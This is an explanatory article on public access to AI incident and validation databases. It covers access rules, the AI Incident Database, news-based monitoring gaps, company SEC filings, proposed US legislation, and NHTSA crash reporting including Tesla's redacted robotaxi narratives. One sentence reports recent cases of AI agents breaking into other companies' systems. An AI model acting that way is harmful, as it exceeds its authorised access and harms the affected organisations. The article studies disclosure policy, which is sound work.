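# Public Access to AI Incident and Validation Databases

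## What these databases contain and who can read them

An AI incident database records events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. An AI validation database holds test data or test results that people use to show that an AI system performs safely in its intended use. Regulators, hospitals, companies and volunteers keep these databases. Some publish every entry online, while others publish part of each record, only totals, or nothing.

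Many of the models for these databases come from older industries. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven American reporting systems for drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars, computer networks and AI. All eleven make some information public. The public sees aggregate summaries of near-collisions between aircraft, while researchers can search the drug reports in bulk. Only one of the eleven, the non-governmental AI Incident Database, covers AI in general.

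Driving has both kinds of database. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires certain manufacturers and operators to report serious crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. Anyone can download the records filed under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Each record gives the company's name, the make and model of the car, the month, the road conditions, what the car hit, and a short narrative of what happened before, during and after the crash.

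The Safety Pool Scenario Database, which the University of Warwick launched with the company Deepen AI, is a validation database of driving scenarios for testing automated vehicles. In one scenario, a car cuts into the test vehicle's lane on a motorway at sunset while another car is ahead and to the right. Developers can use these scenarios in simulation or in the real world to see whether the vehicle copes (Safety Pool, 2021).

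The sunset scene is test data, and a record that a particular vehicle braked in time is a test result. In medicine, the test data might be several thousand scans with known diagnoses, and the test result might be the share of cancers that a program found in them. A reader can learn from the results how well a product did, but can use the test data to prepare for the test. Some organisations therefore keep a hidden test set, which they withhold from developers so that nobody can fit a system to it.

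### Incidents, near misses and adverse events

Specialists disagree on what counts as an incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) classify the possibilities by how close they come to harm. For example, if driving software fails to recognise cyclists when the sun is low, that flaw is a hazard. Once a company puts the software on public roads, the hazard becomes a hazardous situation. If the car turns across the path of a cyclist who manages to brake, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the car hits her, that is a harm event. Wei and Heim count near misses and harm events as incidents, and hazards and hazardous situations as "issues". The distinction is useful in practice because people can notice an event when it happens, but someone has to test the system to find a hazard.

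Databases, definitions and laws differ on whether an incident must involve actual harm. The AI Incident Database also includes near harm and alleged harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential danger. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the European Union's AI Act likewise concentrates on harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses, while American state laws on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) also cover some events before harm occurs.

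In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused no harm. A database limited to harmful incidents would have left out about four in five of those reports.

Medicine also has adverse event reports, which state that a patient suffered, or could have suffered, harm in connection with a medical product, whether or not the product was the cause. Similarly, NHTSA requires a company to file a crash report after it receives notice of a crash, even if the company has not verified the account or disagrees with it. Open incident databases also hold allegations as well as established facts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, includes this caution about its own findings. The number of entries therefore shows how many events people reported, which may be more or fewer than AI systems caused.

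### Who files the reports

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Under mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups may report incidents, often with clear guidelines, and usually to an agency or a professional body. Citizen reporting is similar, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations.

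Voluntary, mandatory and citizen reporting each leave gaps when used alone. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared. Mandatory reporting covers only the organisations and events that the regulation lists. Citizens seldom think of the government first. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. CSET recommends using all three types of reporting together. The US Food and Drug Administration already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting in its drug reporting system, where manufacturers must report and doctors and patients may.

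Reporting an incident to an agency does not by itself make the report public. Wei and Heim use "reporting" for informing the institution that oversees the product, "sharing" for circulating information among trusted parties, and "disclosure" for releasing it to the public or to the people affected. Access rules govern what happens to a report after the agency receives it.

### Five access rules

Most databases follow one of five rules, or a mixture of them.

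1. Open to all. Anyone can read the whole record without giving a reason. The AI Incident Database works broadly in this way.
2. Open with redactions. Redaction is the removal of particular fields or passages from a record before publication. Anyone can read what remains, as with NHTSA's crash files.
3. Open to approved researchers. A researcher applies, explains the project and accepts conditions, and then sees detail that the public does not.
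4. Confidential with public summaries. The keeper withholds the original reports and publishes totals, trends or de-identified accounts, which lack the details that would show which person or organisation a record concerns. NASA, the US space agency, handles voluntary reports about aviation safety like this.
5. Regulator only. The public learns nothing about individual events and may not know how many there were.

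Safety Pool mixes open and restricted access. The University of Warwick describes it as a public database, but Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that users earn credits by submitting scenarios and spend them on access to more. The database had more than 250,000 scenarios at its public launch, and a company with nothing to contribute would presumably see fewer of them. Access can also be graded, so that the public, researchers and regulators see different parts of the same record. A plan for telecommunications in India would set access separately for each field in a record.

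An invented crash illustrates what the rules do. At 6.40 pm on 14 March 2026, an Orrin Cabs driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane on Alder Street and knocks down Maria Thorne, a 34-year-old cyclist, breaking her wrist. In its narrative, the company explains that low sun blinded the right-hand camera and that the software mistook her for a road sign.

| Field | Full record | Public version with redactions | Approved researcher's version | Public summary |
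|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Orrin Cabs | Orrin Cabs | Orrin Cabs | Nothing |
| Date | 14 March 2026, 6.40 pm | March 2026 | 14 March 2026, early evening | First quarter of 2026 |
| Place | Alder Street | City | District | State |
| Vehicle number | All 17 characters | First 11 characters | A code | Nothing |
| Software version | 8.2 | "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION" | 8.2 | Nothing |
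| Narrative | Whole text | The same redaction label | Text without names | "Low sun played a part in 4 of 11 collisions" |
| Injured person | Maria Thorne, 34, broken wrist | Cyclist, injured | Cyclist in her thirties, broken wrist | One of 11 injured cyclists |

The regulator can read the full record under every access rule. The public can read all of it if the database is open, and none of it under a regulator-only rule.

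The redacted column follows NHTSA's practice for dates, vehicle numbers and confidentiality. Companies may claim that three of the fields are confidential business information: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative. Confidential business information is information a company gives a government, which the government may withhold because it is commercial and private. According to the data dictionary in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the redaction label shows only that a company has made such a claim, not that the agency has accepted it. The US National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024) lists the redacted file separately from the unredacted one, under the title "Public Use Copy".

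The redacted version identifies Orrin Cabs, so readers can add this crash to the company's total, but it leaves out the sun. The summary mentions the sun without identifying the company. Which version is better depends on what publication is for.

### What publication is supposed to achieve

Accountability is the most familiar aim of publishing incident reports. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that if reports stay inside the company that built the system, outsiders cannot analyse them, hold the company responsible or make the public aware of the risk. Publication should also let other developers learn, so that a second taxi company can test its cameras against low sun before one of its cars hits a cyclist. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both aims, because the two often call for opposite designs.

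The third aim is independent checking. Gailmard and colleagues describe how researchers have searched the Food and Drug Administration's public drug reports for undetected interactions and rare reactions, and how outside experts can use such data to test the regulator's conclusions. Finally, publication is supposed to help a hospital choose diagnostic software, a patient decide whether to accept its use, or a family pick a car. Incident counts alone are weak evidence for these choices. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they travel, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road.

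Critics of publication make four objections:

- Published records may give away a company's trade secrets or expose the private life of an injured person.
- People and companies that fear lawsuits, fines or embarrassment may file fewer reports if the public can read them.
- Developers may game what they can see, by fitting a system to a published test or by improving a published figure without improving safety.
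- A detailed account of a weakness may help attackers to exploit it.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that crash narratives can be valuable to researchers and the public, and objected to a system that lets companies redact them. But it accepted that some proprietary technical details may deserve protection.

### Why the field matters

The kind of event partly determines how strong each objection is and how likely there is to be any record to publish. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. A fatal collision involving a self-driving car gets through easily. A credit-scoring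 model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably does not, because no victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

People on the road usually know about a crash at once, and a driverless car tends to record it in detail. But NHTSA points out that cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and a manufacturer that receives little data from its cars may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts it. A crash's exact date, street and vehicle number could identify the people involved. Misuse is a smaller concern, though a rival might learn something about the software.

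A misread scan can go unnoticed for months, and the patient sees the diagnosis but not the software behind it. If a tumour turns up the following year, someone has to re-examine the old image to work out whether the program, the radiologist or neither was at fault. An employer or insurer could misuse the health information in the patient's record, and removing the name may not be enough to prevent this. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on attacks that recover sensitive information even after organisations have replaced names with codes or merged records into groups.

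When a model is leaked, meaning that someone has copied it from the developer's computers without permission, there may be no injured person or bystander. The developer's security staff are the most likely to notice, but they may not. Publishing a report would identify the company and perhaps some of its employees, but the danger comes from the technical detail. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. A security report therefore needs more information about the attacker and the attack, and that information would be useful to another attacker. Experts who contributed to the study also warned that attackers might target the reporting infrastructure itself.

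Wei and Heim distinguish between sharing security vulnerabilities, which carries risks, and sharing safety hazards, which is critical to learning. But developers can often patch a security flaw, which weakens the case for keeping it secret. This is the basis of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker of the flawed system first and the public later, usually after a fix or a deadline. If a model has leaked through a security flaw, this process can help get the flaw fixed, but nobody can recall the copies of the model.

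## The AI Incident Database: an open record built from news reports

The AI Incident Database is a public website that collects accounts of harm and near harm involving AI systems, mostly from the news. Its founder, the machine-learning safety researcher Sean McGregor, began work on it in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that aviation and nuclear power already kept systematic records of their failures, while AI companies had no shared record and kept repeating each other's mistakes.

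Anyone can submit an article through a form on the site. Editors review the queue of submissions, using a published guide to decide whether each article describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. Each accepted incident gets a number, a title and a public page that groups the articles about it. Visitors can search the articles, browse by company or type of harm, and download the complete database.

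A typical entry, Incident 1695, appeared on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page in September 2026. Software that transcribes medical appointments reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's record. The entry shows the headline and opening of a broadcaster's article, links to it, and names the patient, as the article does. Because the database draws on accounts that are already public, its editors have little confidential information to redact, but they also seldom have the version number or logs of the software involved.

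Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in a full copy of the database dated 27 July 2026. The database holds several times as many reports as incidents. In October 2025, it had 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a larger record with less human editing. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to gather news stories and group those about the same event. It added about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. At that rate, it added more every four months than the 1,140 incidents the AI Incident Database had collected by then.

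The monitor's extra entries need some cleaning. *Whose Risks Count?* had to check each one for actual harm and for an AI system that contributed to it, and then merge duplicates. The monitor still supplied 6,129 of the paper's 9,001 incidents. The other 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar hand-edited collection. The monitor is probably better for breadth, and the edited databases for finding out what happened in a particular case.

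### What gets into the record

An event enters either database only if it is recognised, disclosed, captured and within scope. Each condition favours some events over others.

People more readily recognise harm from AI when it is sudden and visible. The Australian patient knew that AI was transcribing her appointment because the clinic had asked for her consent. A job applicant rejected by software may receive only a standard letter. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, databases built from news over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse harm.

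*Whose Risks Count?* found that the companies that provided or deployed the AI systems reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. The research organisation GovAI found a similar reporting gap in recent cases of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* attributes public knowledge of these cases to independent researchers, government evaluators and voluntary statements by the companies involved.

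Whether an incident enters the database depends on press coverage and on someone submitting the article. Abraham and colleagues note that minor events are under-represented, and they found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving incident and its report. Some delays are much longer. A Kansas broadcaster reported in October 2022 that a police lieutenant had used a network of licence-plate cameras to monitor his estranged wife, but the article did not reach the database until September 2026.

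The Kansas case also shows how a database's scope affects which incidents it includes. The cameras presumably worked as their maker intended, and a person misused them, so a database limited to malfunctions would leave the case out. McGregor writes that the AI Incident Database is still refining its criteria after eight years. Changing the criteria can change the number of incidents counted, even if everything else stays the same.

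The losses multiply because each stage's pass rate applies to the events that survived the previous stage. Suppose that delivery robots knock down 1,000 pedestrians in a year and hiring software unfairly rejects 10,000 applicants. All the figures below are invented.

| Stage | Collisions: pass rate | Collisions left | Rejections: pass rate | Rejections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | | 1,000 | | 10,000 |
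| Recognised as an AI failure | 90% | 900 | 5% | 500 |
| Disclosed | 50% | 450 | 10% | 50 |
| Captured | 60% | 270 | 40% | 20 |
| Within scope | 100% | 270 | 90% | 18 |

The overall pass rate for collisions is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1, or 27%. For rejections it is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.18%. The database would therefore hold 15 collisions for every rejection, although rejections were ten times as common.

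### What a trend can show

Comparing years is safer than comparing types of harm, provided that the pass rates stay the same. If robot collisions double, entries also double, from 270 to 540. But if one death makes newspapers more interested in robots and disclosure rises from 50% to 75%, entries rise by half, to 405, even though the number of collisions hasn't changed. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) cites a jump of almost 50% in the OECD's count between April and October 2025. We can't tell from the count alone whether there were more incidents or more disclosure.

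Even a real rise in collisions may only mean there are more robots on the pavement. *A pragmatic classification framework* recommends estimating harm separately from exposure (the opportunity for harm to occur), and not classifying a trend when there is too little evidence for either. It also warns that one entry can cover many harms. A search of the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two 2024 entries described one case each, but the twelve from 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases because a few of them summarised large numbers of conversations.

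Abraham and colleagues compared the database's 75 self-driving incidents with California's more complete record. The state requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, and it publishes the miles they drive. The researchers concluded that statistical models of news-based data can't measure risk by themselves. They think a panel of experts can use the data with other evidence to judge whether a kind of harm is rare, spreading or established.

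Readers may mistake such a judgement for a measurement. In early 2026 the database's blog declared that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale that included the words "study finds". McGregor lists this coverage among the database's achievements. Abraham and colleagues, including McGregor, treat it as a reason to make such declarations more carefully.

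The entries are more dependable as examples than as a measure of how often failures happen. A clinic about to buy transcription software can learn from Incident 1695 that such software may falsely record drug use, and can test for it.

### The same incidents in company filings

Companies listed on US stock markets can also mention an incident in their public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Chincholikar and Chawla examined how often they do so. They fixed their method in advance, then matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated from 2019 to 2026 to 21 US-listed companies that had developed or deployed the system involved. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident and graded the most specific mention they found.

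| Most specific mention in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Most of the mentions in the first two rows involved financial or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors accounted for two of the four specific mentions, both about its self-driving unit Cruise, and one came with a restructuring adjustment of $478 million. In the fourth, Meta named a lawsuit. The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest.

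The study shows that an investor who read only the filings would miss nearly all of these incidents. It doesn't show that companies concealed them, since every one was already in a public database, and a company may have discussed it in a press release or an earnings call, which the researchers did not search. It also doesn't show that anyone broke the law, since a company has to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important.

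The sample excludes incidents that the press missed and those involving private or foreign-listed companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, but the share without a specific or legal mention was still 92.5% when the researchers removed the five companies with the most incidents. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the legal row, so the count of four specific mentions is more reliable than the combined count of seven. Seven cases are too few to tell whether companies are more likely to mention severe incidents.

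*Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with the types of risk described in companies' filings, and suggests that the filings are least likely to cover harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. They covered the relevant type of risk for only 2% of these harms, compared with 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings before and after described no risk of that type. Securities law focuses on risks to investors, and this loss fell on the outlets instead.

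### Why companies keep quiet

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records to a shared network of databases. In June 2026 he wrote that this had not happened, and he blamed much of it on the law. Under American tort law, a plaintiff suing over an injury or loss has to establish a harm. An honest incident record describes the harm and its cause, and plaintiffs can demand it in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The companies that best understand their failures therefore have the most reason not to record them. McGregor points to a March 2026 jury decision that found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

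Hoefer (2026) describes the same difficulty in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A candid report may state when a company discovered a failure and what its engineers knew at the time. This information helps prevent the next incident, but it also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, disagrees. She told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed reporting system reduces the risk of litigation, because a company that learned from reported incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. This is plausible for a company that fixed the problem, but one that recorded a fault and did not fix it would be worse off than a company with no record.

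McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn the incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. He admits that this needs careful design and says he is working on it with the research group Arcadia Impact. He advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and to label the data as such. Governments have decades of experience coordinating reports of software flaws, and powerful companies are less likely to resist a security database than one that helps people sue them.

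It is odd that the founder of an open database recommends private ones, and the advice to companies has a drawback for the public. After the invented taxi crash on Alder Street, Orrin Cabs would test its cameras against low sun, but a rival would not know to do the same. The injured cyclist could lose more, because to win a claim she might need to show that the company already knew about the fault, and an internal record may be the only proof. If the lawyers' involvement keeps that record out of court, the company still learns from the crash, but she may be unable to prove her claim.

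Keeping incident records private also removes a reason for companies to improve. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research which found that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. McGregor has also argued for public statistics, telling Bloomberg Government in 2025 that without them, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one.

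Still, a private record is better than none, and companies contribute so little now that the public would lose little at first. The danger is that private learning becomes an accepted substitute for disclosure. A company could reduce the public's loss by publishing the engineering requirement ("test cameras against low sun") without describing the crash that led to it. Other developers would learn something from it, but nobody could use it to hold the company to account. Laws that protect people who report incidents might also help, and aviation has long used them.

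### Proposals for a US government database

A government database could collect incidents that journalists never hear about. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, where developers, whistleblowers and others could report failures and security breaches. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a later policy memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto proposed placing the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets standards but does not regulate. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Robusto argues that databases without a legal guarantee of confidentiality mostly contain incidents that the media covered.

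The memo is less clear about what the public would see. It names two models, the aviation reporting system and NIST's National Vulnerability Database of software flaws, and describes both as confidential. But organisations around the world consult the vulnerability database, while the aviation system withholds its original reports. The model a hub followed would determine whether outsiders could check its conclusions.

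Congress has considered a narrower plan. U.S. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026. Ross's replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST set up a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. NIST could run the database itself or have a university or research institution do so, and all reporting would be voluntary.

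The text defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm follows. This is close to what Wei and Heim call a hazard. The definition may make reporting easier, because a company could describe a weakness without admitting that it had injured anyone. For incidents, the text would only have NIST convene experts to consider a voluntary process and judge whether tracking is useful and worth its cost.

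The bill leaves almost everything about publication open. NIST would support the development of "norms" for disclosure, including when it is appropriate to make a flaw or an incident public, and would consider policies on sharing the reports. The bill does not require NIST to publish any entries. It also does not promise confidentiality to people who report or protect them from lawsuits, so it would not remove the fear that McGregor describes. However, in the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, the sponsors name the National Vulnerability Database as their model, which suggests that they expect some publication.

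The House Science Committee passed the bill as part of a package (House Science Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*). As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A similar bill cleared the same committee in September 2024, and AIP's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) lists no action after that. A rival bill, H.R. 9477, would instead require developers of certain models to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Act*).

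Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to broad reporting requirements. He told Bloomberg Government that they would burden developers and might "not produce information that's all that useful". He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also expects that reporting could expose companies to litigation, and that a proposal with that effect would have little chance of becoming law.

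His objection has some force, because more reports would still not show how often a system fails. But it doesn't apply to H.R. 9333, which compels nobody to report. That bill is more likely to bring in too few reports, since McGregor waited eight years for voluntary contributions and received hardly any. The objection also applies poorly to the Future Society's plan. Jeanmarie would require reports only of serious events, such as deaths and disruption to critical infrastructure, and leave near misses voluntary, which is close to what Thierer wants. California's rule for self-driving tests is a similarly focused mandate. Abraham and colleagues could use its reports to check the news-based record because they cover every collision and come with the miles driven.

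## Crash reports for self-driving and driver-assistance systems in the United States

NHTSA issued its crash-reporting order in 2021 because its existing rules gave it little information about automated cars. Under those rules, manufacturers reported deaths and some injuries every three months, and only after someone had alleged a defect. They did not have to say whether the car had an automated system. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) calls the reports filed under the order a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems.

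The order applies to 106 named manufacturers, developers and operators, and it treats two technologies differently. A self-driving system, such as the one in the robotaxis of the company Waymo, does all the driving within the conditions its maker designed it for. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and so is the product it sells to private owners as Full Self-Driving. For crashes within the order's 30-second window, these deadlines run from when the company receives notice:

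| What happened | Driver assistance | Self-driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A truck towed the car away, but none of the above happened | No report | 5 days |
| There was only property damage, and it probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report | 15th of the following month |

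Before an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA relaxed the deadline because its follow-up often took several days to begin, and because most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The agency now expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports and 5,400 self-driving reports a year. At roughly two hours per report, the industry would spend about $2.4 million a year on reporting.

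A company can keep a field out of the public file by properly claiming confidentiality for the software version, the narrative or whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA then withholds that field until its chief counsel rules on the claim.

Federal agencies need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect information like this. The last approval dated from March 2023 and ran for three years. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for another three years. The Department of Transportation calls this request a "reinstatement", presumably because the old approval had run out. Most of the 14 public comments supported the extension, and many also proposed changes, but NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. Companies have continued to submit reports, and the public file includes a Tesla robotaxi crash from September 2026.

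### Seventeen robotaxi crashes

For most of a year, Tesla withheld the narrative of every crash involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, as confidential business information. Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility and the other self-driving operators published their narratives, which show the kind of information such redactions hide. For example, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14065*, a copy of one Avride filing, describes a pickup truck that drove through a red light in Dallas and collided with an Avride car that had a green light. The published text omits only the day and the street names.

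In May 2026 Tesla refiled its reports without the confidentiality claim. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the substance of all 17 narratives, which run from July 2025 to March 2026. The electric-vehicle news site had often criticised the redactions. Sorted by what happened, the crashes fall into five groups:

| What happened | Crashes | Example |
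|---|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 | A city bus sideswiped it at a red light |
| A car or an animal moved into the Tesla's path | 2 | A car reversed out of a parking aisle |
| The software drove into something stationary | 5 | The car backed into an electricity pole |
| A remote operator drove into something stationary | 2 | The car hit a metal fence |
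| A tyre punctured and the car touched a kerb as it pulled over | 1 | |

Someone else's movement led to nine of the 17 crashes, so the redactions had mostly hidden evidence in Tesla's favour. Before the release, the number of software failures could have been anywhere from none to all 17. From the narratives, five crashes appear to be software failures, all at 18 mph or less and none with a reported injury. In each of the five, the car hit a small or awkwardly placed object (a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb or the bed of a parked tow truck), a pattern that a total could not reveal.

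The redacted file was most misleading about the two crashes under remote control. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and did not continue. The safety monitor inside asked for help, and a remote operator took over, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla's reports list the self-driving system as engaged in both cases, presumably because it had been running within the previous 30 seconds. Readers of the redacted file would therefore have blamed the software for crashes that a person caused. If the cause was the operator's training or view of the road, a software update would not prevent similar crashes.

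Tesla's own accounts of these crashes are a few sentences long and leave some questions unanswered. In the crash that sent a safety monitor for medical evaluation, an SUV hit the Tesla from behind as it moved forward at 2 mph while yielding. The SUV's driver was probably at fault, but Electrek asks whether overcautious driving makes such collisions more likely. An outsider would need video or a comparison with human drivers at similar intersections to find out.

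There has been at least one other release. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* quotes the narrative of the September 2026 crash, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care.

Tesla was not as open about the driver-assistance systems in its customers' cars, which account for far more crashes. On 1 September 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) counted nearly 4,000 Tesla reports, about 85% of the industry's total for driver assistance. Tesla had withheld the narrative in 99.9% of them, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had withheld essentially none. In mid-November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still relied on redacted records.

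### The Washington Post's lawsuit

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA in 2024 to obtain the withheld driver-assistance data. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. Tesla joined the case on the agency's side.

*Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (Hurd, 2025) reports Tesla's argument that disclosing the data would harm it in two ways. Rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of each version of Tesla's technology, and so learn cheaply what Tesla had spent a great deal to find out. They could also draw mistaken conclusions from reports that reflect only a preliminary investigation, and use those conclusions to promote their own cars.

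The first harm is a result of shared learning, since other companies benefit from what one company paid to learn. The second harm is hard to separate from accountability, since an accurate narrative may also deter buyers. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* replies that a crash on a public road should carry "a heavy presumption of transparency" and that its details should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

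The court had to apply a narrower test. Exemption 4 of the Act covers privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. Information counts as confidential only if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, and a government promise of secrecy strengthens the claim. The agency must also show that disclosure would foreseeably cause harm, and it must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the protected part.

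On 25 March 2026 a federal district judge in Washington ruled partly for each side. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) and Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) summarise the decision:

| Information | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's versions and narratives | NHTSA may withhold them | Tesla kept them private, and disclosure would cause competitive harm |
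| Whether a Tesla was within its designed conditions | NHTSA had not justified withholding it | The parties still disputed whether disclosure would cause harm |
| Other manufacturers' information | NHTSA had not justified withholding it | The agency relied on the companies' requests and its own past decisions, which were not enough |
| Exact crash locations | Undecided | The privacy interest looked slight, but the judge wanted more information |

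To decide whether the information was confidential, the judge considered how Tesla itself treats it, so the openness of Tesla's competitors did not count against the company. The judge also found that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on NHTSA's habit of granting its confidentiality requests, which helped Tesla's case. This reasoning is a little circular, because the agency's past willingness to keep Tesla's information secret became a reason to continue doing so.

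The *Post* pointed out that Tesla owners can see some of the same data on their phones or the car's touchscreen. The judge replied that a driver's access to individual data points did not make the collected data public. In an earlier case about Tesla records, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), another plaintiff cited news stories and leaks. The court required him to identify specific public information that duplicated what the agency was withholding. A newspaper report of a crash would rarely meet that standard, because the reporter has not seen the car's data.

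The harm requirement led to a different result for the designed-conditions field. A narrative describes what the car did, and a rival could use version numbers to follow the system's progress from one release to the next. The designed-conditions field records only whether the car was within the conditions Tesla designed the system for. It is hard to see what a competitor could copy from that, although the public could learn from a run of crashes outside those conditions that Tesla lets drivers use the system where it shouldn't.

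Neither summary mentions an appeal. The judgment was partial, and in American federal courts a party usually cannot appeal until the judge has decided the whole case.

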